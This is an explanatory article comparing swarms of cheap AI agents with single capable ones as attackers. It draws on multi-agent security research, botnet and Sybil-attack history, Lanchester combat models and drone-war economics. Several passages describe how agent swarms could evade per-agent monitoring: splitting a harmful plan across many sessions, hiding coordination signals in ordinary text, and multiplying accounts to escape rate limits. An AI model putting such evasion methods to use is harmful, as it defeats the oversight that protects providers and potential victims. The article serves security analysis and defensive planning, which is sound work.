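# Swarms of cheap AI agents and single powerful ones: are distributed attacks harder to defend against?

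## What a swarm of AI agents is and what is being compared

A swarm of AI agents is a group of AI programs that act on their own and coordinate towards a shared aim. A director may assign the work, or the agents may divide it among themselves. Security researchers study swarms because a group can, in principle, split up many harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or filling a forum with fake opinion. The term reached a wider public in September 2026, when CBS News explained it in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

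The worry about swarms is that many cheap AI agents might succeed where defenders would have stopped a single powerful one. Companies and governments have mostly prepared for one capable attacker, or one dangerously capable model, which they can watch, limit or test. Someone who runs many agents of modest ability might get around those precautions. The agents could send more attacks than the defenders can handle, look for weaknesses in more places, and split a job into parts that each seem harmless before combining the results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls guarding against a single advanced system "comparatively simple", since the defender mainly has one entity to monitor. It warns that many small agents working in parallel can undermine the common assumption that an agent with restricted abilities is safe.

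Much of this began as forecasting. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes its stance as "anticipatory" and aims to list threats that groups of agents make possible but that few people have yet seen in practice.

### Agents, models and tokens

Here, an AI agent means a language model that acts in steps using software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, and on its own it only answers requests. To turn it into an agent, an engineer wraps it in ordinary code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds each request to the model, passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a code runner, feeds the result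 back in, and repeats the process.

The model and harness are both software, so copying an agent takes almost no effort. Training a leading model is very expensive, but as Hammond and colleagues point out, its maker can spread that cost over millions of running copies. The main limit on the size of a group is the price of running it. Providers commonly charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes, which is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Researchers also count tokens to measure how much computation an attempt used.

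A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Its maker usually runs it on machines it controls, so it can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are available for anyone to download and run outside the maker's supervision. A model can be both frontier and open-weight. "Weak" is also relative to a date, since a model that is modest today may well have been at the frontier a year or two ago.

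### Independent agents and swarms

In a swarm of AI agents, what one agent does depends on what others have done or found. If a hundred agents work on the same problem but exchange nothing, they are independent agents rather than a swarm, connected only by the person or program that collects their results.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts arrangements of agents by who talks to whom. Besides the single agent and the independent group, it describes a centralised group, in which all communication passes through an orchestrator (an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents). In a decentralised group, the agents talk directly to one another. A hybrid group has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents talk to one another.

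Schroeder de Witt and colleagues define a multi-agent system to include agents that interact by changing something they share, as well as agents that send each other messages. A defender who watches only the messages would miss one agent leaving a file in a shared folder for another to act on an hour later.

Some writers use "swarm" more loosely. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) applies "unruly swarms" to any population of agents whose joint behaviour would be unpredictable even if each agent were well behaved, whether or not the agents share an aim. A market full of competing trading agents could qualify. Such unpredictability is a real problem, but it is different from an attack, in which the agents do share an aim.

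### Three comparisons that people run together

The question of whether many agents are more dangerous than one can refer to any of three comparisons, and evidence on one is of little use in judging the others.

The claim about cheap swarms compares **many weak agents with one strong agent at equal cost**. Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per token as a frontier model. For the same money, an attacker can buy one long attempt by the frontier model or twenty by the small one. The small model is the better purchase only if twenty mediocre attempts, or twenty small contributions, add up to what one good attempt would achieve. They can when the job is guessing passwords, but not when it is translation, because twenty people who know no Greek can't do the work of one translator, however well they organise themselves. A fair test needs a matched budget, meaning that the one agent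 and the many may spend the same total in tokens or money. Otherwise the group may win only because it spent more.

Another comparison is **many copies of a strong model against one copy**, where no agent is weak. One respondent quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, worried less about a sudden leap by the first AI to match human ability in every area than about many such systems working together faster than people could oversee them. That concern is about very capable agents, so it doesn't support the claim about cheap ones.

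Budgets also matter, as Tran and Kiela (2026) show in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave a lone agent and several kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning, excluding the question and the final answer. The test questions required chaining several facts together. With 500 tokens, the lone agent averaged 39.0% correct across four models and two question sets, compared with 37.6% for a team whose members worked one after another and 38.0% for a team of debaters. Several of the teams did better than the lone agent at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela say that a budget that small produces no useful reasoning from any of them.

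Tran and Kiela explain this result by arguing that every note one agent passes to another is a kind of summary, and a summary can hold no more information about the right answer than the full record behind it (I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where Y is the answer, C the record and M the notes). The argument is sound, but it assumes that a single agent can hold the whole record and make full use of it. They expect teams to catch up when the record becomes too long or too noisy for one model to use well. An attacker may face the harder problem of a target that never shows any one account the whole record, in which case the inequality gives no reason to prefer a single agent.

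Quizzes also differ greatly from tasks in which an agent has to act, see what happens and adjust. Kim and colleagues tested tasks of that kind, giving every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. A group under an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But every kind of group did worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, and independent agents scored 70.0% lower. Extra agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of a task. So a group seems to help most where one agent struggles, which gives some support to the claim about weak agents but doesn't show that a weak group can match a strong individual.

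The last comparison is between **coordinated agents and the same number working independently**. Only this comparison isolates the effect of coordination. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study of AI attackers on practice networks, distinguishes three set-ups. In the first, a single agent works with its tools. In the second, a lead agent starts helpers that run in parallel without seeing one another's work. In the third, the helpers share a communication channel. The lead agent chooses how many helpers to start. After early trials, the experimenters kept the team with the shared channel for later tests because it could coordinate across separate parts of a network.

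Coordinating agents does not always give the best results, though. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested several arrangements of agents on 20 targets, each with one known flaw. Independent agents had the highest rate of confirmed finds, at 64.2%, while a single agent was cheapest, at $0.058 per confirmed find. The better choice therefore depends on whether the attacker cares more about cost or success rate. The arrangement also mattered less than whether agents could inspect a target's inner workings. Across all arrangements, agents with that access confirmed 67.0% of flaws, compared with 32.7% for agents without it.

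Independent agents also don't check each other's work, so more errors get through. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent groups multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups in which an orchestrator reviewed results before combining them. An attacker can tolerate a high error rate if wrong guesses have no consequences and a right one is easy to recognise, but the same error rate could ruin the attack if a wrong move sets off an alarm.

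### What numbers might buy an attacker

The most obvious advantage of a swarm is volume. If five hundred people ring a small restaurant at the same moment, nobody can book a table, even though each call is ordinary. Attackers already do this to websites by flooding them with traffic from many machines, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a forerunner of attacks by AI agents. Sending more attacks at once than a defence can handle is called saturation. It takes little skill from each participant, and often little coordination beyond timing.

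A swarm can also search more widely than a single agent. A thief who tries the door of one parked car will probably find it locked, but fifty thieves who take a street each will probably find a car that somebody forgot to lock. To keep them all out, every owner has to remember every time. The advantage shrinks if all the searchers look in the same places. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, which researchers call correlated failure, and a hundred copies that overlook the same things may find little more than one would.

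A swarm can also divide work so finely that no part looks harmful. Suppose pharmacies will sell each customer only two packets of a medicine. A dozen friends can each go to a different pharmacy and together buy twenty-four. Every sale follows the rules, and no pharmacist sees the total. Hammond and colleagues give the example of people with limited access who each gather a harmless piece of information and together reconstruct a secret. They also distinguish attacks that depend on the number of agents from attacks that combine different abilities, where one agent can do what another cannot or will not. An attack can do both, but combining abilities may require only two agents.

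These advantages are hard to combine. A flood of activity is easy to notice, so an attacker who wants volume usually gives up secrecy. Spreading the work thinly can help hide it, but someone or something has to divide the task, track the pieces and put them back together, and a defender might find that weak point. Wide search can work without any coordination. Evidence that a swarm can exhaust a defence therefore doesn't show that it can avoid detection.

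### Defences built for one large threat

A defence designed for one large threat evaluates each agent, account or model separately. The most familiar kind is per-agent monitoring, in which an AI company's software examines each session and flags the ones that look like preparation for an attack. This can work well when the warning signs appear together in one session, but if a plan is split evenly across forty sessions, every one of them may pass. The alternative is group-level detection, which looks for patterns across many agents, accounts or sessions.

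Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call the underlying difficulty "non-compositional" security, meaning that agents that are each safe can combine into an unsafe system. They also argue that even a defender who reads every message may miss coordination, because agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking text. If they are right, checking each agent individually would not establish whether the group is safe.

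Per-account limits, by contrast, cap how many requests or tokens one customer may use in an hour, or how many times one user may try to log in. They slow a single attacker down whatever the attacker intends. But someone with a thousand accounts has a thousand allowances, so how well the limits work depends on how well the company can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

Before releasing a model, developers also test what it can do, including whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, as far as they knew, security tests of the leading models covered only individual systems. A model that can't carry out an attack alone in such a test might be able to as one of fifty agents, or with help from another company's model that the testers didn't include.

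Some laws impose duties based on a model's size. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its provider, once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Because only the computation used in training counts toward this threshold, adding more agents to a swarm does not push the model they run on over it.

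## Botnets and false identities before AI agents (1982 to 2022)

Decades before anyone built an AI agent, defenders faced attacks that combined many weak machines or accounts. Some attacks used hijacked household devices to flood websites with traffic. Others used accounts that looked like separate people but belonged to one person. None of this software could plan, so its history shows fairly clearly how much numbers alone help an attacker, and which defences worked.

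### Floods from many machines

A denial-of-service attack makes a website unusable by sending it more traffic than it can handle. When all the traffic comes from one machine, the site's operator can find its internet address and block it. A distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS, uses many machines, which the attacker has usually hijacked without their owners noticing. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines controlled by one attacker. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), warns public bodies that these attacks are difficult to trace and block because they come from so many sources.

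Much of the difficulty is telling attackers from real visitors. Suppose 200,000 home devices together send 600 gigabits (600 billion bits) per second. Each device sends only three megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one video stream, so a rule against unusually heavy users would catch none of them. A stricter rule would block real visitors too. Home internet addresses also pass from one customer to another, so a blocklist soon starts to block innocent people. Even a perfect blocklist is useless if the site applies it at its own end of the connection, because the attack traffic has already filled that connection. Someone with much more capacity has to drop the traffic before it gets that far. After the Mirai botnet had demonstrated this publicly, the Los Angeles Times (2016) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had written, "Largely it's a matter of bandwidth."

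The Mirai botnet appeared in August 2016 and spread to cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed its growth, partly from its attempts to find new victims, recorded at 4.7 million monitored internet addresses. Mirai infected almost 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at 200,000 to 300,000, and later peaked at about 600,000.

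On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second. The site had suffered 269 attacks since mid-2012, and this one was 35 times the average size. It was also nearly twice as large as any attack previously seen by Akamai, which protected the site for free. Krebs recounts in *The Democratization of Censorship* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016) that Akamai gave him about two hours to leave once its paying customers began to have problems. Another firm quoted $150,000 to $200,000 a year for similar protection, which few individuals could afford, while the attackers had paid nothing for the cameras and routers they used. The site came back under Project Shield, a free Google service for journalists.

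A month later, a flood of traffic, largely from Mirai devices, disrupted Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address book. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the attacker was targeting gaming services, since some of the same commands were also aimed at PlayStation's servers. That would make the disruption to the other sites a side effect.

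Botnets have grown much larger since then. In November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects more than a fifth of the web, blocked an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the size of the attack on Krebs. It lasted 35 seconds, according to *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026). Small attacks are far more common. Cloudflare counted 18.2 million network-level attacks in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier, and 98% of them stayed below one gigabit per second (Cloudflare, 2026). That is still enough for most targets. A tenth of a gigabit per second can overwhelm a server or website, according to Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year (Cloudflare, 2026).

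### How many traitors a group can tolerate

An attacker can flood a website from outside, but other attacks involve joining a group that makes decisions together, such as a set of computers that keep copies of the same records and compare them. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out how many faulty or dishonest members such a group can have before the honest ones can no longer count on agreeing. They illustrated the problem with a group of generals, some of them traitors, who are camped around an enemy city and communicate by messenger.

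One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Three generals can't guarantee this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack", and the other lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and he can't tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. Since the commander might be loyal, he has to attack. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives "retreat" has to retreat, whatever the other lieutenant tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore split the two by sending them different orders.

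A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then follows the majority of his three reports. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the loyal lieutenants each have two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

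In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by showing that a method that worked for a smaller group would also let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. If a method let 3f generals tolerate f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would then control only f parts, which the method could tolerate.

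If 33 hostile members join a group of 67 honest ones, the total is 100, which is exactly 3 × 33 + 1, and the honest members can still be sure of agreeing. If a 34th joins, that guarantee fails, because the total is 101 and a group needs at least 103 members to tolerate 34 hostile ones. An attacker joining from outside therefore has to add at least half as many members as there are honest ones to break the guarantee.

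A 34th hostile member removes the guarantee that the honest members will agree, but it doesn't give the hostile members control of the group. The honest members may still agree most of the time. The limit applies only where a hostile member can misreport what somebody else said. If members sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, the honest ones can agree despite any number of hostile members. But signatures don't stop hostile members from voting, and Lamport and colleagues point out that a few of them can swing a majority vote when the honest members are almost evenly divided.

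Tolerating traitors also takes many messages. With the paper's method, four generals exchange 9 messages to tolerate one traitor, while seven exchange 156 to tolerate two. Engineers later found methods that need far fewer messages, but the threshold can't be lowered for unsigned messages.

### One attacker with many identities

All of this assumes that the group can count its members. Lamport and colleagues specify that whoever receives a message knows who sent it, which is reasonable for computers wired together in one building. On an open network, a computer usually knows the others only by the names they present, so one person may be able to pose as 34 members by opening 34 accounts, even if they could never recruit that many accomplices.

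Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, concluded that one party can always pose as several in any realistic large network without a trusted authority. If new identities are free to create, a single attacker can create enough of them to reach any threshold that depends on counting members.

Douceur considered how a computer might check newcomers by itself. It could give each of them a task that uses up a machine's resources, such as solving a puzzle or storing a large file, so that one machine would struggle to pass under two names at once. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so a machine with 34 times that member's resources can pass as 34 members. The computer also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve puzzles under one name after another, without limit.

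Asking existing members to vouch for new ones has a similar weakness. If a new member needs five others to vouch for it, an attacker who controls five accepted identities can add any number of new ones. Douceur notes that if each hostile party can pose as g members, a system that can tolerate a share φ of hostile identities can tolerate only a share φ/g of hostile parties. For example, if each party poses as ten members, a limit of one hostile identity in three becomes a limit of one hostile party in thirty.

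An authority can prevent false identities by tying each identity to one party. It may be a company that issues certificates or the organisation that allocates internet addresses. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate the problem completely, but somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities. Mirai's operators, for instance, used real cameras at real addresses with honest owners, so a rule of one identity per device would not have blocked any of them.

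### Organised crowds and harmless questions

A crowd can distort a decision without false identities. In brigading, people organise in one place to vote, post reviews or file complaints together in another, so that a small group's view looks like general opinion. A restaurant with forty reviews can lose its good rating in an evening if thirty strangers from a forum each give it one star. The strangers may have one account each, and some may be sincere, so checking identities doesn't help.

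Moderators look instead for what the accounts have in common, such as arriving through the same link within the same hour. They can then freeze the vote or give newcomers' votes less weight. But a real scandal also draws a sudden crowd, so a moderator who shuts out a brigade may also shut out people responding to the scandal. Brigading still required someone to recruit the crowd, a limit that AI-run personas later weakened.

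Database designers also had to deal with people who pool harmless answers to work out a secret. Suppose a firm's pay database gives only average salaries for groups of five or more. Somebody asks about a team of ten and learns that their average is $50,000, for a total of $500,000. A colleague asks about nine of the same ten and learns that their average is $48,000, for a total of $432,000. Although both questions obeyed the rule, together they reveal that the tenth person earns $68,000.

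Statisticians deal with this by adding a small random error to each answer, an idea researchers made precise in 2006 under the name differential privacy. The errors hide any one person's contribution, but they tend to cancel out over enough answers, so the database also has to limit how much it reveals in total. That limit has to cover everyone who might pool their answers, rather than each account separately.

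### Which defences worked

The most dependable defence against floods has been to have more capacity than the attacker. Cloudflare reports a capacity of 500 terabits per second across more than 330 cities, about sixteen times the size of the record attack. Software does the filtering, because 96% of the attacks in the third quarter of 2026 ended in under ten minutes, before a person could have done much. Other firms have a smaller margin. Kerner (2026) reports in *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets* that Netscout doubled its capacity in July 2026 to 33 terabits per second, barely more than the record. Extra capacity helps however simple or sophisticated the bots are, and whoever controls them. But only a few large companies can afford enough of it, so most other sites have to rely on one of them for protection. Adding capacity also works better for network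 traffic than for work that people must check, because a company can't add trained staff as quickly as it can expand its network.

Recognising bots by their shared traits depended heavily on the bots being simple. Mirai's makers kept its behaviour simple so that it would run on many kinds of device, and every probe it sent in search of victims carried the same numerical quirk. Antonakakis and colleagues saw this quirk 116.2 billion times in the traffic they recorded over seven months, when chance would have produced it about 86 times. Of the addresses they sampled from the attack on Krebs's site, 96.4% belonged to devices that were sending these probes. This early form of group-level detection worked so well because hundreds of thousands of bots were running nearly the same program.

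A flaw that many devices share can also be fixed in all of them with one update. In November 2016 a variant of Mirai spread through a flaw in routers that Deutsche Telekom had supplied to customers, and the company quickly fixed the routers with an automatic update. Many cameras and recorders could not update automatically, and their makers often had no way to contact the owners.

A small fee or phone check for each identity can deter an attacker who needs thousands of identities while hardly bothering an honest person who needs only one. This defense doesn't depend on the bots being simple or centrally controlled, and current proposals for identifying AI agents rely on much the same idea. However, an attacker with enough money can pay the fee, and one who steals identities can use those that other people have paid for.

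Taking down command servers, by contrast, depended on the botnet being centrally controlled. Mirai's bots waited for orders from servers whose addresses researchers could find in the program. Akamai ran an imitation bot that connected to these servers and recorded 64,000 attack commands from 484 of them. If the authorities seize such a server and the bots have no other source of orders, the operator can no longer use them, even though they are still infected. Computerworld notes that botnets now more often spread control across many machines, which makes the people behind them harder to find.

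The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the largest recent operation of this kind. In March 2026, American investigators seized domains and servers belonging to four botnets that together had hijacked more than three million devices, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the operators. Two of the botnets, Aisuru and KimWolf, had carried out the record attack of November 2025.

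It is hard to tell how much the operation achieved. Cloudflare's figures imply that there were about 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, which was almost over when the seizures took place. The number rose to 805 in the second quarter and fell to 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the operation may explain the fall, but new variants of the botnets have since appeared. Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, reported in September that police action had some effect but that attacks were growing more intense.

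Prosecution works because a botnet of any size may have only a few people behind it. By February 2017 Mirai's author had been named in public and police had arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom case. But by then the program's source code had been public for months, and competing operators were using it to build their own botnets. They also attacked one another, with Mirai attacks targeting 47 of the 484 command servers. Police have since pursued customers too. In 2026 Operation PowerOFF, which involved 21 countries, targeted more than 75,000 people who had used services that sell attacks, but it led to only four arrests. Prosecution can work even against complex bots that don't share a server, but it requires finding a person who gave the orders or paid for the attack, in a country whose police will act.

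## When numbers beat quality: models from war and security economics

Mirai's operators brought down large websites by flooding them with traffic from cameras and routers that were almost harmless individually. This is an easy case for large numbers of weak attackers, because each device only has to add its share of the traffic. Military analysts have spent more than a century working out when many weak fighters can beat a few strong ones, and economists and security researchers have since added their own models. Most of these models are simple enough to work through by hand.

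### Lanchester's laws

In the early twentieth century, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester compared the value of more soldiers with that of better ones. Under his square law, an army's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. Thirty ordinary soldiers have a strength of 1 × 30² = 900. Ten elite soldiers who are each nine times as effective have the same strength, 9 × 10² = 900.

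Effectiveness here means how fast one unit puts enemy units out of action. Suppose thirty ordinary soldiers fight ten elite ones. Each ordinary soldier puts an average of 0.01 enemies out of action per minute, and each elite soldier 0.09. The ordinary soldiers then put 0.3 elite soldiers out of action each minute, which is 3% of ten. The elite soldiers put 0.9 ordinary soldiers out of action, which is 3% of thirty. Both armies therefore shrink at the same percentage rate. Numbers count twice because a larger army fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

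MacKay (2005) derives the law in *Lanchester combat models*. If there are R red units and G green ones, with effectiveness r and g, then dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, it stays positive, so green must run out of units first.

The square law assumes all the units on each side can fight at once. In a narrow passage where soldiers meet one against one, the extra soldiers have to wait their turn. A side's strength is then each soldier's effectiveness multiplied by the number of soldiers, which is Lanchester's linear law, and it takes ninety ordinary soldiers to match the ten elite ones. MacKay adds that, at least early in the battle, something close to the linear law may apply even on open ground when a few greatly superior units face a crowd, because the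 superior units never have to search for a target.

A large army also loses much of its advantage if its units arrive in separate groups. Suppose 200 red units meet 100 green ones that are each three times as effective. Red's strength is 40,000 and green's is 30,000, so red wins with 100 units left. If green instead fights the red units in two groups of 100, one at a time, each group has a strength of only 10,000. Green beats both and still has about 58 units. Under the square law, an attacker with many weak units has to coordinate them to strike together.

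Real battles fit the square law poorly. According to MacKay, analysts who fitted a more general formula to past battles got very different results from one battle to the next, so such formulas are of little use for prediction. One analysis of a range of battles implies that strength grows with roughly the 0.7 power of numbers, rather than the square. With that exponent, about 230 ordinary soldiers would be needed to match the ten elite ones.

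Terrain can also affect how much numbers help. *Ant warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) describes battles staged in the video game Age of Empires II, where a small army of knights could beat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on an open map. When water divided the map into narrow routes, nine knights could beat up to 70. The researchers then put 20 large meat ants in a container with up to 200 small Argentine ants, and fewer meat ants died when wooden strips divided the floor.

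Defenders of computer systems can build narrow passages too. If a website accepts only ten password guesses an hour for each account, wherever they come from, a thousand attackers get no more guesses at an account than one would. But they could use up the guesses and lock out the account's owner.

### Saturation

A defence with a fixed capacity can look perfect until an attack exceeds that capacity. If an air-defence unit can stop 80 drones in one raid, it stops every drone in a raid of 80 but lets 20 through in a raid of 100. Every drone added after that also gets through, so doubling the raid to 200 increases the number that get through sixfold, from 20 to 120. Timing matters as much as the total, because the unit would stop all 200 if they came in four groups of 50 and it could reload between groups.

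Real defences usually let some attackers through before reaching their limit. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a simple formula for the expected number of hits when missiles are fired at a ship: Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). The ship divides its D interceptors evenly among the A attacking missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship.

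Suppose a ship has 200 interceptors that each work 70% of the time, and every surviving missile hits. Against 100 missiles, the ship can fire twice at each, and about 9 hit. Against 200 missiles, it can fire only once at each, and about 60 hit.

People who check security alerts also have a fixed capacity, but overloading them works less reliably. Suppose a team can check 80 alerts a day, and an attacker hides one real intrusion among 99 false alarms. If the team picks alerts at random, it has a 20% chance of missing the intrusion that day. The attacker would have to raise the total to 800 alerts to make that chance 90%. Unlike a missile, an alert can wait until tomorrow, so the attacker may gain only a delay, though that could be enough for someone who needs a few hours to copy files.

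### A minimum level of ability

In Lanchester's formulas, enough extra units can make up for any lack of quality. A simulation of drone battles in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this isn't always practical. One swarm flew towards a target while another tried to stop it. Every drone could shoot at its nearest enemy, and the attackers steered around the defenders. In one run, with 40 drones on each side and identical weapons, the defenders ended up chasing the attackers from behind, and the attackers destroyed both the defenders and the target.

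The researchers worked out an "effective" number of attackers from runs with many combinations of numbers and weapons. The defenders need about twice that many drones to win. Doubling the actual number of attackers doubles the effective number, but doubling their rate of fire raises it by only about half. Numbers therefore matter more than rate of fire, though less than they would under the square law.

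Clark and colleagues give the example of a planner who must stop 50 attackers and can buy either of two kinds of drone. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has only two-thirds of their range, while the other matches them in both firing rate and range. By their formula, the planner would need about 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the longer-range ones.

But when the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the effective number of attackers rose by a factor of 10 to 100, probably because attackers could steer around the defenders without coming within reach. A planner in that position might need thousands of drones, and would do better to buy fewer drones with longer-range weapons. The exact threshold applies only to this simulated battle, which the researchers haven't checked against real drones. But a swarm of AI agents could face a similar problem if no agent can recognise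 a security flaw when it finds one.

### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

Russia's attacks on Ukraine allow a rough comparison of what cheap and capable weapons achieve for the same money. Russia has relied heavily on the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, an analysis of Ukrainian air force reports up to December 2024 by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the drone's cost at about $35,000. About 90% of the drones failed to reach their targets, so Russia spent roughly $350,000 for each target it struck. Its most cost-effective missile, probably the Kh-22, got through 94.6% of the time but cost around $1 million per target struck.

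For the same money, the drones struck nearly three times as many targets as the missiles. But each drone carried about 110 pounds of explosive, compared with about 2,200 for each missile, so the drones were the better purchase only against targets that a small explosion could damage.

A defender who answers cheap drones with advanced missiles can spend far more than the attacker. The newest interceptor for the American Patriot air-defence system costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal, enough to buy about 110 Shahed drones. In OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026), Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a research organisation, said this disparity had let Iran drive up the cost of its war with the United States.

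The defender may run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. The United States had 2,330 of the newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 in the first 39 days. Replacements take about three and a half years to arrive. By July 2026 only 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors of all kinds remained, according to CSIS estimates that Korte (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. Cheap drones explain only part of the depletion, because American forces also relied heavily on Patriots to stop ballistic missiles.

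Cheaper defences can reverse the cost advantage. Ukraine shoots down Shaheds with heavy machine guns, sends them off course with false navigation signals and attacks them with small interceptor drones. One interceptor, the Sting, costs about $2,500, according to Just Security. Even if Ukraine needed five Stings to stop each Shahed, it would spend $12,500 to destroy a $35,000 drone.

Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered drones. They cost more than the earlier ones, but stopping them will also be expensive for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026).

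Peter Mitchell, a US Army air-defence officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that an interceptor's price should be compared with the damage it prevents, rather than with the price of the drone. By that measure, a $4 million interceptor that protects a $2.5 billion destroyer is worth firing at anything with more than a 0.16% chance of sinking the ship. But Mitchell agrees that using such missiles against $500 drones is unsustainable. However valuable a ship is, it can also run out of interceptors if enough drones attack.

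### Repeated attempts

An attacker who needs only one success can benefit from numbers without overwhelming the defender. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, 300 attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. When p is 0.1%, 300 attempts give about a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

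This formula lets us compare cheap agents with an expensive one on the same budget. If a frontier model succeeds 15% of the time and a small one costs a twentieth as much per attempt, the small one is the better purchase when each of its attempts has more than about a 0.8% chance of success.

Sending many agents works only if their attempts are independent, and you can't tell from a success rate whether they are. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time may have a 1% chance against every target, in which case repetition helps. Or it may always succeed against one target in a hundred and never against the others. If so, 300 copies sent against a single target still have only a 1% chance, because if one fails, they all do. Using several models helps only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. If the 300 agents run on three models, and all copies of one model succeed or fail together, the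 attacker has in effect made three attempts, with a combined chance of about 3%.

Attackers who don't care which target they breach can get around this by trying many targets. If one company in a hundred is vulnerable, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable company. Copies of a single model are therefore more useful to a criminal looking for any company to extort than to a spy who has to get into one particular ministry.

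Alarms also limit how much repetition helps. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of making the defenders shut down the whole attack. If the attacker makes one attempt at a time, the shutdown is twice as likely to come first, so the attack's chance of success can't exceed one in three, however many attempts are planned. Launching all the attempts at once may avoid this limit if the defenders respond slowly, but it also makes the attack easier to notice.

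None of this requires the agents to communicate, but communication can keep their work from being lost. Clark and colleagues also simulated underwater vehicles that divided up an area to search and were sometimes lost before they could report back. In one example, vehicles that didn't share information covered only 66% of the area. Vehicles that exchanged data could preserve one another's findings and search the parts that were missed.

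Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If three independent checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the checks share a blind spot, attacks that exploit it will get past all of them.

### When both sides invest more

Defenders can also buy more drones or run more AI agents. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when both sides increase their efforts together, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, both in ground invasions and in the search for software flaws.

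Their software example concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker has found but the defender hasn't. A flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker, because the defender can fix it. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero-days. The table shows the results for a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

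| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

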